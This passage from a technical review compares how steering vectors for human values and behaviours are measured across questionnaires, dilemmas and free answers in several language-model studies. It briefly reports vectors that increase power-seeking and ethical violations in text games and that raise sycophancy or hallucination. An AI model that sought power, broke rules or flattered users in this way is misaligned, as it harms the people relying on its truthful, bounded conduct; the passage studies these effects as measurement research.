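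The rest may come from the content of the replies. The prompts define security to include harmony and stability in relationships as well as in society, and about 40% of the benchmark's questions concern relationships. A model acting to protect people close to it might favour cautious advice that keeps a family or friendship stable, and people who value security may like such advice too. The benchmark is public, so researchers could test this by checking which security replies GPT-4o rated higher after the benevolence prompt.

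### How far the two studies conflict

*Value Portrait* compared the benevolence prompt with no profile, whereas Hyland and colleagues compared theirs with a neutral persona. Benevolence rose clearly in both studies when measured against other profiles. Against the unsteered model, it rose by 0.11 on *Value Portrait* and could have risen by at most 0.39 on either PVQ-RR benevolence scale. The different baselines may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict over benevolence.

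The wording of the tests could explain some of the remaining difference. The Lancaster persona names benevolence and adds "love", and PVQ items describe caring for others fairly openly. The follow-up study rewrote the PVQ-40 items to make their values less obvious. Five of the eight models then rated items for the same value less consistently, although the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

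One comparison holds the model constant, though it involves no steering. *Value Portrait* also tested GPT-4o-mini, the Lancaster model, without a profile. Its centred scores were almost tied, at 0.46 for benevolence and 0.43 for security. On the PVQ-RR, the same model's two benevolence scores averaged about 1.4 points higher than its two security scores. Temperature and prompt wording also differed, so the instruments may not explain the whole gap. Still, if two tests differ this much in how far they place benevolence above security before any steering, a benevolence prompt could easily seem to change that ranking on one test and not on the other.

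## One steering vector scored on four kinds of test

The benevolence experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differed in model, prompt and baseline as well as in test. Han and colleagues kept the model and the steering the same and changed only the test. They added vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and scored the steered model on PVQ ratings, written answers to PVQ items, dilemmas and *Value Portrait*. On average across the ten values, the vectors raised the target value on all four tests. The tests gave less consistent results on which kind of vector works better, and in a smaller model two of them often differed on whether the target value rose at all.

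### Making the vectors

Each value has two steering vectors, both made by the averaging and subtraction described earlier. The paper's "intrinsic" vector, or spontaneous vector, is built from answers given without a value instruction, and the prompted vector is built from answers given with one. Han and colleagues drew each instruction at random from 500 versions, made from five templates with 100 wordings of the value's definition each, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing.

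GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer on a five-point scale, from strongly opposing the value to strongly supporting it, to sort the answers into two groups. The averages cover every token (a word or part of a word) in each group.

The piles may differ in topic as well as in value. The spontaneous vector for tradition makes the model more likely to write "heritage" and "ancestral", but also "picturesque" and "iconic". Perhaps many of the answers that expressed tradition were about places to visit.

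The two vectors for a value point in partly the same direction. To see what each contributes alone, Han and colleagues removed the overlap. For vectors u and v:

remainder of u = u − [(u · v) / (v · v)] v

Subtracting the part of u that lies along v leaves a remainder at right angles to v. This shortened the prompted vectors by 32% to 73%. It must shorten the spontaneous vector in each pair by the same percentage, because the percentage depends only on the angle between the two vectors. If one remainder steers much better than the other, the reason can't be that the other vector lost a larger percentage of its length.

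### What the four tests have in common

For the ratings, the model chose one of the six verbal PVQ labels for each portrait, under three prompt wordings. For the free-text version, it answered each PVQ-40 item in its own words, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o also wrote 3,000 dilemmas on 30 topics, with instructions not to name the value at stake. The researchers checked them by hand and discarded 27. GPT-4o-mini compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to each dilemma and picked the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or called a tie. On *Value Portrait*, the model being tested rated how close 284 replies were to its own thinking.

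These tests overlap. The free-text PVQ has the same items as the ratings. *Value Portrait* also uses a rating scale, and its labels come from correlations with people's PVQ scores. The dilemmas share neither the items nor the format, but GPT-4o-mini both sorted the answers used to make the vectors and judged the dilemma responses. If it consistently misjudged benevolence, for example, the vectors would reproduce that error and score well for it. This is probably a small problem, since GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched those of three human annotators 91.5% of the time on 300 items.

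The dilemmas are also a weaker test of priorities than they seem, because the judge considers only the target value. A steered answer can win by dwelling on that value while recommending the same action as the unsteered answer.

### Ratings against free text

The table gives the English results for the 7B model (about seven billion parameters), averaged over the ten values. Each figure is the shift on the value the vector targeted.

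| Vector | Ratings (1 to 6) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Spontaneous remainder | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Both full vectors pass the basic test on both instruments. The rise in ratings is large partly because this model's unsteered ratings are low. In a related experiment at strength 5, the prompted vector raised its average score on the target values from 2.92 unsteered to 5.76, close to the maximum of 6.

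On ratings, the prompted remainder keeps 54% of the full vector's effect and the spontaneous remainder keeps only 12%. On free text, they keep 46% and 55%. The free-text scores don't support the conclusion a researcher would draw from the ratings alone, that nearly all the spontaneous vector's steering power comes from what it shares with the prompted one.

The reversal, 0.57 against 0.52, means very little. If the model answered each of the 40 items once, the 0.05 difference is about two points in total, and a judge model's scores could easily vary by that much. Han and colleagues also ran the test in four other languages, using the vectors extracted from English. The next table shows the prompted vector's lead over the spontaneous one, calculated from their results. A negative figure means the spontaneous vector did better.

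| Language | Full vectors, ratings | Full vectors, free text | Remainders, ratings | Remainders, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.08 | −0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 0.66 | −0.15 | 2.54 | 0.31 |

On ratings, the prompted vector leads in every language, with or without the overlap. On free text, which vector leads depends on the language, and for the remainders the lead averages only 0.04, so the two remainders are best treated as tied there. That a large, consistent lead on ratings disappears on free text is much better evidence that the instruments differ than the reversal in English is.

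Vocabulary is one possible explanation. For benevolence, the prompted remainder makes the model more likely to write "caring", "generosity" and "kindness", and Chinese words for the same ideas. The spontaneous remainder promotes "topics", "discussing" and "conversations", which have little to do with benevolence. PVQ portraits describe values fairly openly, so a vector that promotes value words may be well suited to raising the ratings.

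The prompted remainder may also damage the model's writing. Only 20% of two-word sequences in its answers to the dilemmas were distinct, compared with 40% for the spontaneous remainder, and the gap remained after correcting for length. A judge could mark down repetitive text even when it expresses the value, whereas a rating needs only a short label. This is a guess about why the lead vanished, because Han and colleagues measured repetition on the dilemmas and not on the free-text PVQ. A second judge scoring the same answers for fluency would help test it.

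The steering formula also multiplies every vector by the same strength without first scaling the vectors to equal length. If the prompted vectors are longer, they steer the model more strongly, and that accounts for part of their lead on ratings.

### When the two scores move in opposite directions

In the 7B model, ratings and free-text scores shifted in the same direction for 19 of the 20 combinations of vector and language. The exception was the spontaneous remainder in Korean, which lowered ratings by 0.58 and raised free-text scores by 0.26.

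The agreement is much worse in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model about a fifth of the size. The table shows results for the full vectors at strength 4, as for the larger model.

| Language | Spontaneous, ratings | Spontaneous, free text | Prompted, ratings | Prompted, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.23 | +0.13 | −0.30 | +0.56 |
| Chinese | −0.39 | +0.29 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Spanish | −0.44 | +0.56 | −0.84 | +0.63 |
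| French | +0.41 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Korean | −1.92 | −0.18 | −2.55 | −1.12 |

The two scores move in the same direction in five of the ten pairs, as expected by chance. In English, the same prompted vector fails on ratings but succeeds on free text, with the same model and items. Some of these shifts could be noise because they are small, but the Spanish shifts are less likely to be noise.

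Strength 4 may be too much for this model. Ratings of the value the vector was meant to strengthen fell by an average of 2.55 on a six-point scale, which suggests that the model could no longer use the Korean answer labels properly. But the tests still conflict at half that strength. At strength 2, the prompted vector lowered Korean ratings by 1.59 while slightly raising free-text scores (by 0.13). A researcher who tested only ratings would therefore reject a vector that they might have kept if they had tested only free text.

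### Choosing the layer on the test that reports the result

Before the main experiments, Han and colleagues chose which layer of the model to add the vectors to, and at what strength. They tried each layer at strengths from 1 to 10 and kept the layer with the highest average PVQ score. PVQ scores kept rising with strength, so choosing by PVQ score alone would have meant using the highest strength tested. Instead, they used the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points. For the 7B model this was 4.

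The layer was chosen using PVQ ratings, and MMLU scores limited the steering strength. This favours the PVQ in comparisons with the other tests. Suppose that steering at one layer raises ratings by 2.0 and wins 55% of the dilemmas, while steering at another raises ratings by 1.7 and wins 70%. The procedure picks the first layer, so the vector looks strong on ratings and mediocre on dilemmas. If the layer were chosen using the dilemmas instead, the vector would look strong on dilemmas and mediocre on ratings.

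The best of many layers can also come first partly because of chance variation in its PVQ answers, and scoring the vector on the same items counts that variation as an effect. Averaging over ten strengths reduces this problem, but it also lets strengths 5 to 10 influence the choice of layer, even though they damaged the model too much to be used.

The tuning can't explain why the vectors worked on the dilemmas, because the dilemmas weren't used for tuning. If anything, that makes the result more convincing. But the tuning does weaken the comparison between ratings and free text. It could also affect the comparison between vectors, if the prompted vectors work best at the layers that suit questionnaires. The remedy is to choose the layer using one instrument, score on another, and then swap them. If the prompted remainder still led by about a point on ratings when the layer was chosen using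 the dilemmas, the original tuning could not explain the lead.

### Benevolence

An average over ten values can hide a failure on one of them. Han and colleagues found that some values responded less to steering than others did. They attribute this to a ceiling effect and give benevolence as their main example.

One of the dilemmas concerns Emily, a team leader with a deadline, and Jake, a colleague with problems at home. The unsteered answer already includes a private conversation, flexible hours and sharing out Jake's work. Steering with the spontaneous benevolence vector adds counselling and a statement that Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours. The rest of the advice is much the same, so although the steered answer is firmer, a judge has little reason to prefer it.

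A ceiling is plausible for the dilemmas but less so for this model's ratings, since the unsteered model averaged only 2.12 on PVQ-40 benevolence in the follow-up to *Value Portrait*. The prompts differed, so the baseline may have been higher here, but the same model's score could well have plenty of room to increase on one instrument and hardly any on another. A benevolence vector would then seem strong on ratings and weak on dilemmas even if it had the same effect on the model's priorities in both tests.

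To support the ceiling explanation, Han and colleagues added four more models and correlated the unsteered PVQ scores with the shifts. The correlation was −0.66 for spontaneous vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones, so values that started higher tended to rise less. They take this to confirm that weak shifts reflect high starting scores rather than poor vectors.

That conclusion is too strong, because the unsteered score is part of the shift. If steered and unsteered scores were completely unrelated and varied equally, then:

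correlation of unsteered score with shift = −1 / √2 ≈ −0.71

The observed figures are close to this. A ceiling would produce a negative correlation, but so would ordinary noise in the unsteered scores. Neither correlation shows that a benevolence vector would have done better if the unsteered scores had been further below the ceiling.

Better evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. Han and colleagues report changes relative to the unsteered model.

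| Vector | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Spontaneous power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Spontaneous benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |

The effects all go in the direction Schwartz's circle predicts, and the model doesn't have to describe itself in the games. But which vector has the larger effect depends on the target value. For power, the prompted vector has the larger effect on both scores. For benevolence, the two vectors have almost the same effect on power-seeking, and the spontaneous one reduces violations more. Someone who chose between the benevolence vectors by their average PVQ ratings would pick the prompted one, which does no better in these games. The games test benevolence only indirectly, because a model can seek less power without caring more about others.

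### Effects on the other values

The PVQ tables give raw shifts, and only for the target value. A vector that made the model agree more with every portrait would therefore score well, particularly in a model that rates most portraits low before steering.

There is some reason to think the prompted vectors do this. Han and colleagues subtracted the spontaneous vector from the prompted vector for each value and compared the ten differences. Their average cosine similarity was 0.476, higher than expected if prompting only strengthened the value in question. Adding their average direction to the model made it follow some instructions unrelated to values, such as marking gender in a translation, though it didn't help with strict formatting. On the project page, Han and colleagues describe the prompted components as acting more like direct control through instructions.

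The same pattern appears when they compare their vectors with directions that other researchers extracted for altruism and forgiveness. The spontaneous power vector has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with altruism, about what unrelated directions would have, while the prompted power vector has 0.23. Prompting for power hardly makes it more altruistic, so the extra similarity probably comes from extracting both directions with persona prompts. This resembles method variance, but it comes from how the researchers built the vector, not how they scored it. Steering with the average difference alone and then giving the model the PVQ would show how much of the prompted vectors' lead is not specific to any value.

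The value-specific part looks sounder. When Han and colleagues mapped the directions common to the spontaneous and prompted vectors, the ten values formed clusters that fit the circle. But this result concerns directions inside the model, and is little evidence of how far a benevolence vector moves security or power scores.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) examines that question with seven steering methods and about 26,000 examples covering 20 values. One group of methods includes contrastive activation addition, which averages and subtracts activations much as Han and colleagues do. The relationships among this group's vectors matched Schwartz's theory moderately well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Another group, which includes BiPO, a method that trains a vector on preferred answers, steered the target value about as well, but its vectors showed little of this structure. Vectors that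 matched the theory better also shifted other values in a more human-like way, raising compatible values and lowering opposed ones. Two methods can therefore steer the target equally well but affect the model's other values quite differently. The match to the theory was worse in models trained to follow instructions, which include both of the Qwen models above.

### Steering decisions without changing definitions

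In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) varied how abstract the task was. They steered six open models with three to nine billion parameters toward ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and patriotism. These differ from Schwartz's ten values and don't include benevolence.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant and 400 irrelevant sentences, explained each one in a short passage, and scored every token from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. Zhang and colleagues used 720 of the 800 passages to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts the relevance score from the model's activations. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that correlated best with GPT-4o's scores. They used the direction that this probe detects the value with, scaled to a standard length, as the steering vector.

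The researchers tested the steered models on three tasks. In the first and most abstract, they gave the model a general description of a concept, taken from the 80 passages held back from training, and asked whether it related to the value. In the second, they described a concrete event, such as children deciphering a diary found in an attic, and asked whether the event related to curiosity. In the third, they asked the model to choose what to do in a situation, for example between a treasure hunt and a piano class. For each task, they measured how the probability of each answer changed with steering strength.

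Steering shifted the model's decisions and its judgements about events, but not its interpretation of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model.

The abstract task may have had less room to show an effect. For the events, the researchers dropped cases where the unsteered model was already nearly certain of its answer. The abstract descriptions were developed from sentences written to be strictly relevant to the value or irrelevant to it. If these were easy for the models, the models would have been nearly certain from the start, and moderate steering wouldn't have changed their answers.

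Steering's failure to move the abstract task doesn't imply that it would also fail to move an abstract questionnaire such as the SVS. The task tests whether the model recognises curiosity in a description, while the SVS measures how important a value is to the respondent. A person can come to care much more about curiosity without changing their idea of what it is, and good steering should have the same result. The shift in judgements about events is more worrying, because a model steered toward curiosity may start to see curiosity where it previously didn't. If a steered model also judged other models' answers, its scores for that value could be biased.

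The decision task is the test most similar to the dilemmas Han and colleagues used, and steering worked on both, even though the vectors came from different sources. Han and colleagues also tried steering along probe directions. The probes detected values very accurately, but steering along them raised PVQ scores less than steering with the averaged vectors did (1.72 against 2.41 for spontaneous values in the 7B model). The shifts Zhang and colleagues found may therefore understate how much steering can change decisions. Giving their steered models the SVS alongside the decision task would show whether a vector that changes a model's choices also changes which values it rates as important.

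## When multiple-choice and open-ended tests disagree

Researchers mostly test steering with multiple-choice questions, and its effect on free text remains understudied, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. The clearest conflicts between the two formats come from studies that steer behaviors such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user, rather than Schwartz's values. These studies still help interpret a PVQ score, because one tests how a vector can raise a multiple-choice score without representing the intended concept.

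### Refusal, sycophancy and hallucination

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took three steering vectors from Rimsky and colleagues (2024) and added them to two Llama 2 chat models. The vectors targeted hallucination (making things up or accepting a false premise), refusal, and sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above the truth).

Each multiple-choice question had two written answers, A and B, and only one showed the target behaviour. The score was the log-probability of that answer minus that of the other. For the open-ended test, the steered models answered 153 prompts in their own words. Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) rated each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers used the median. The table shows the shifts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

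| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
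| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

Averaged over the two models, refusal rises by about 3.3 on multiple choice but changes by −0.13 in open answers (−0.54 to 0.18). Sycophancy falls by 0.48 on multiple choice but rises by 1.11 in open answers (0.57 to 1.75). Hallucination rises on both, by about 3.3 on multiple choice and 1.60 in open answers.

The refusal result holds in each model separately. Sycophancy clearly falls on multiple choice only in the larger model and clearly rises in open answers only in the smaller one, so neither model clearly shows the reversal by itself. The agreement on hallucination comes almost entirely from the larger model.

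The two columns differ in units and steering strength, so only their signs and intervals can be compared. The multiple-choice questions used a strength of 1 and the open prompts a strength of 2, which could help explain why sycophancy appeared only in open answers. Weak steering is a less likely explanation for the refusal result, since refusal did not rise even at double the strength.

The judges seem trustworthy. Two people rated 180 of the 918 answers without knowing the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores. Their ratings differed by three points or more in 17 cases, which one of the researchers, also blinded, settled. The judges' median score had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores, about as closely as the two people agreed with each other. For refusal alone, the correlation was 0.88.

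A reliable judge can still miss an effect if the prompts can't show it. GPT-5.1's scores gave a refusal shift of 0.00 with a zero-width interval, so they can hardly have changed on any prompt. That could happen if the unsteered models already refused nearly every request that a vector might have made them refuse.

### Does the vector follow the letter or the meaning?

A vector built from multiple-choice answers might capture a preference for the letter "C" or the bottom row rather than for the content of option C. Gao and colleagues tested this on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a setting as taboo, normal or expected. On a boat, for instance, cooking is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

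They built each vector with A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, then kept the vector fixed and relabelled the options, for example as A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. After this relabelling, a vector meant to push from "taboo" to "expected" should favour A over B if it follows meaning, but should still favour C over A if it follows letters.

The next table shows the average shift in log-probability by each measure across four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

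| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift by original letter | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original labels, steering multiplies the odds of the target option over its rival by about 100 (e^4.63), but that figure alone can't show which of the two explanations is right. Under every other labelling, the effect follows the option's letter rather than its content.

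The vectors do carry some meaning, though. In the second and third rows, every option has a new letter. A vector that only raised one letter, lowered another and left the third alone would score about −1.5 by meaning in those rows, which is half the letter effect with the sign reversed. The observed scores are less negative.

To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, the researchers also shuffled the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the vector followed the option's name more than its row. When the names changed, a push toward C, for example, became a weaker push toward its counterpart, Z or 3. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in which the vector followed the option's meaning more than its name.

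The tendency also varies by task. On Social Chemistry 101, where models label actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning more than letters under all five relabellings. This may be because the task is closer to a value judgement, but the researchers also steered three of the four models at earlier layers than on NormBank, where the vectors followed letters more than meaning only in later layers.

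Part of the cause is that the researchers built the vector from activations taken just before the answer, when the model had already read the lettered options. When they took activations at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. The effect on meaning also fell, so this change doesn't solve the problem.

Averaging vectors built under all six labellings worked better, reducing letter-following relative to meaning in every model. The gain with the original labels fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who used only the original test would have rejected the better vector.

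Swapping A and B on the published questions left the hallucination and refusal effects at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so the refusal effect didn't come from the letters alone. The vector made the models prefer the refusing answer when they were shown both answers, but it didn't make them write more refusals. Swapping the labels can therefore rule out an effect of the letters, but it doesn't show that a preference will carry over to free text.

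### A second test on newer models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar comparison on four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The multiple-choice score depended on the content of the answer, not the letter assigned to it. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength using one set of questions, while limiting how far scores on three general ability tests could fall. With those settings fixed, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 percentage points on new questions.

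For the open-ended test, GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering again changes sycophancy in open text and again fails to raise refusal. A ceiling effect doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the unsteered refusal score averages 2.62 out of 4. But that average could combine prompts that the models always refuse with prompts that they never refuse.

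The hallucination result conflicts with the earlier study, since steering in either direction raised hallucination slightly. Raj also tested the hallucination vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions not used to build or tune them. In the two-option version, seven of eight conditions moved in the intended direction. The vectors therefore generalized to new questions but not to a new format.

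Hallucination scores plausibly rose in both directions because steering either way makes models a little less accurate, and the judge counts the mistakes as hallucination. The same settings lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 10 points on average. The limit on how much ability the models could lose may also have kept the vectors too weak to affect free text. Nobody checked this judge against human ratings, so where the two studies disagree, the earlier one has the better measurement, though it tested older models.

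### Personality and emotion

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* presents PsySET, a benchmark that scores a steered model's personality in three ways. In the first, the model fills in a questionnaire by rating how accurately each statement describes it. In the second, the model writes a one-sentence reply to a situation, such as losing one's keys before a meeting, and a GPT model rates the reply for the trait. In the third, the model writes an essay, and a classifier trained on human essays estimates the writer's personality.

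For extraversion, fine-tuned models did well only on the questionnaire, whereas a steering vector added at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and the essays. For agreeableness, the vectors made the tone warmer but didn't consistently produce the helpful commitments that score as agreeable on the test. The paper shows these results only in charts.

It does give figures for emotions, where the gap is reversed. The table shows four ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B toward emotions such as anger or joy. The open-ended column shows the share of free answers in which a judge model recognised the target emotion. The self-report column shows how often Llama picked that emotion from a list when asked how it felt.

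| Method | Open-ended | Self-report | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Vector at all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |

The four methods score almost the same on open answers, but their self-report scores range from perfect to worse than guessing. A researcher who used only the self-report would have concluded that the lowest-scoring method failed completely. The two vectors came from different training data, so the choice of layers may not explain all of the difference between them. The instruction's perfect score means little, because a model told to pretend to be angry only has to pick "anger" from the list.

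Frising and Balcells (2025) found the more familiar pattern in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. Then they gave it descriptions of the characters and used linear regression to find, for each trait, the direction in its activations that best predicted the score.

Frising and Balcells tested the extraversion vector by showing the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asking it to choose the five that suited it best. As the steering strength went from −0.4 to 0.4, the choices moved from one extreme to the other. Beyond that range, the model wrote gibberish. They saw little response to steering in the model's open-ended answers.

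The vector also lost all visible effect on the choices when a few sentences in the prompt described an extraverted character. Many applications give the model a character to play, so this may matter more in practice than the weak result on open text.

### Is free text just a weak detector?

A vector might change a model's writing in ways the test doesn't detect. Frising and Balcells raise this possibility themselves, and their study doesn't settle whether the vector affects free text. They read the open answers but didn't score them, and one prompt asked for the primary colours, which an extravert and an introvert would name much the same way. They also added the vector only at the last position of the prompt, so its influence may have faded over a long answer.

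The objection also has some force against PsySET's essay test, whose classifier was right only 60.8% of the time on human essays. Suppose that steering raised the true share of extraverted essays from 30% to 80%. If the classifier makes the same proportion of errors in both directions, then:

measured change = (2 × 0.608 − 1) × 50 points ≈ 11 points

But the same classifier clearly separated high from low extraversion when the researchers steered with a prompt that included examples. Although the classifier is weak, it detected the effect of prompting and hardly detected that of fine-tuning, which is evidence that fine-tuning changed the writing less. The situation test, which doesn't use this classifier, supports the same conclusion.

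The objection mostly fails for refusal in the Llama 2 models. The judges agreed with people and detected changes in the other two behaviours, and the interval rules out an average rise of more than about 0.2 points out of 10. However, those prompts may have left little room for the score to rise.

The results also don't support a general claim that vectors can't express personality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors for personality traits reached an average trait score of 90.8, against 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), how well steering carries over to a new task depends on how natural the steered behavior is in that task. Sycophancy fits this pattern, since a model can be sycophantic whenever a user states an opinion.

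To tell a failed transfer from a weak test, a researcher can add a condition that should work, such as a strongly worded prompt, and score it the same way. If the prompt changes the free-text score and the vector doesn't, the vector's effect failed to transfer, because the test can detect a change.

### Relabelling a value questionnaire

None of these studies used the PVQ or the SVS, so they can't show that a rise in PVQ benevolence is an artefact. They also don't justify discounting multiple-choice scores by a fixed amount, since sycophancy and some of the emotion vectors did better in open text. There is less reason for this doubt about the value vectors that Han and colleagues tested, because they came from free answers rather than lettered options and raised free-text scores in the larger model.

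The danger is greater for a vector built from questionnaire answers. If 6 stands for "very much like me", the vector could learn to favour the number 6. The control is to repeat the PVQ with the numbers reversed, so that 1 stands for "very much like me", and convert the answers back before scoring. If a preference for meaning (*m*) and a preference for high numbers (*n*) simply add up, then:

shift with normal numbering = *m* + *n*

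shift with reversed numbering = *m* − *n*

In a hypothetical example, a benevolence vector raises the score by 1.5 with normal numbering and by 0.3 with reversed numbering. The average, 0.9, is the part of the increase that depends on what the answers mean, and half the difference, 0.6, is the part that depends on how they are numbered. Both runs should be compared with the same unsteered baseline, and neither should reach the end of the scale.

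Reversing the numbers won't detect a vector that makes the model more likely to choose "very much like me" whatever the item, because those words mean the same thing in both versions. Centring the scores would remove much of that effect.

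## Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

The studies of refusal and sycophancy changed the questions along with the format, so the content could explain some of the disagreement between their multiple-choice and open-ended scores. *STONIC* is a more controlled test because it had the same models give ratings, make choices and write free answers about the same situations. It didn't steer the models, but a steering study needs this baseline. If two tests already detect different things in unsteered models, there is little reason to expect steering to shift their scores in the same way. A conflict found after steering may therefore have existed before it, which running both tests on the unsteered model would show.

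### Four tests of the same models

The researchers combined 5,144 situations: 104 from *Value Portrait*, 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas (choices facing an AI system), 1,360 from DailyDilemmas and 680 from MoralChoice. They gave these to 35 model configurations, all with open weights, 20 of which had been trained to follow instructions.

Each *Value Portrait* situation has five written responses, and each of the other situations has two. The models rated each response on its own with the six PVQ labels. They also chose one response from every pair, shown in both orders, and wrote their own short answer to each situation without seeing the responses. Separately, they completed the PVQ-40, which shares no items with the situations.

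A model can favor different advice depending on whether it rates responses, compares them in pairs or writes its own. In one *Value Portrait* situation, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan.

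### Do ratings predict choices?

For each pair, a model scores 1 if it chooses the response it rated higher, 0 if it chooses the one it rated lower, and 0.5 if it rated them equally. The effect is the average score minus 0.5, so it is 0 at chance and 0.5 at most.

Suppose a model faces ten pairs and rated both responses equally in four of them. In the other six, it chooses the higher-rated response five times:

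effect = (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 − 0.5 = 0.20

Without the ties, the effect would be 5/6 − 0.5, or 0.33. A model that uses only one or two of the labels will therefore have a small effect even if its choices never contradict its ratings.

Seventeen configurations gave enough valid answers for an estimate. Ten of them met every reporting criterion, with a median effect of 0.228. The other seven also had positive effects in all four collections, and these effects were statistically significant overall. They must therefore have failed because too many answers were missing or invalid, not because the models chose inconsistently.

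The link was weakest on *Value Portrait*, with a median of 0.120 compared with at least 0.222 elsewhere. This may be because its five responses are closer in appeal than the two options in a dilemma.

### Ten-value profiles

To identify the values in the answers, the researchers used one model to extract value statements from each text and another, ValueLlama, to judge whether each statement supported or opposed each of Schwartz's ten values. For ratings and choices, they scored the written responses and credited the tested model with the values in those it favoured. For free answers, they scored the tested model's own text. The table shows how closely each model's rankings of the ten values matched across ratings, choices and free answers.

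| Comparison | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices with free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings with free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 with free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The 0.73 correlation is inflated because both profiles use the same scored responses. If ValueLlama mislabels security as benevolence in a response that the model both rates highly and chooses, the error enters both profiles without making them disagree. The correlation therefore partly repeats the finding that ratings predict choices.

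The 0.037 is far below the 0.95 correlation between the Israeli students' ten average scores on two questionnaires. Didenko and colleagues cite the 0.037 as a reason to use only one format in their own test. But the PVQ-40 and the free answers differ in both content and format, and only the free answers need a scorer, so we can't tell from the 0.037 which difference matters most.

The next table ranks the values by their average scores. The columns cover different numbers of models, from 14 for the PVQ-40 to 34 for free answers.

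| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Benevolence ranks in the top four on every test, but conformity ranks ninth on the PVQ-40 and first in the ratings. The choice of situations partly explains this difference. In the free answers, security led on AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, while conformity narrowly led on DailyDilemmas.

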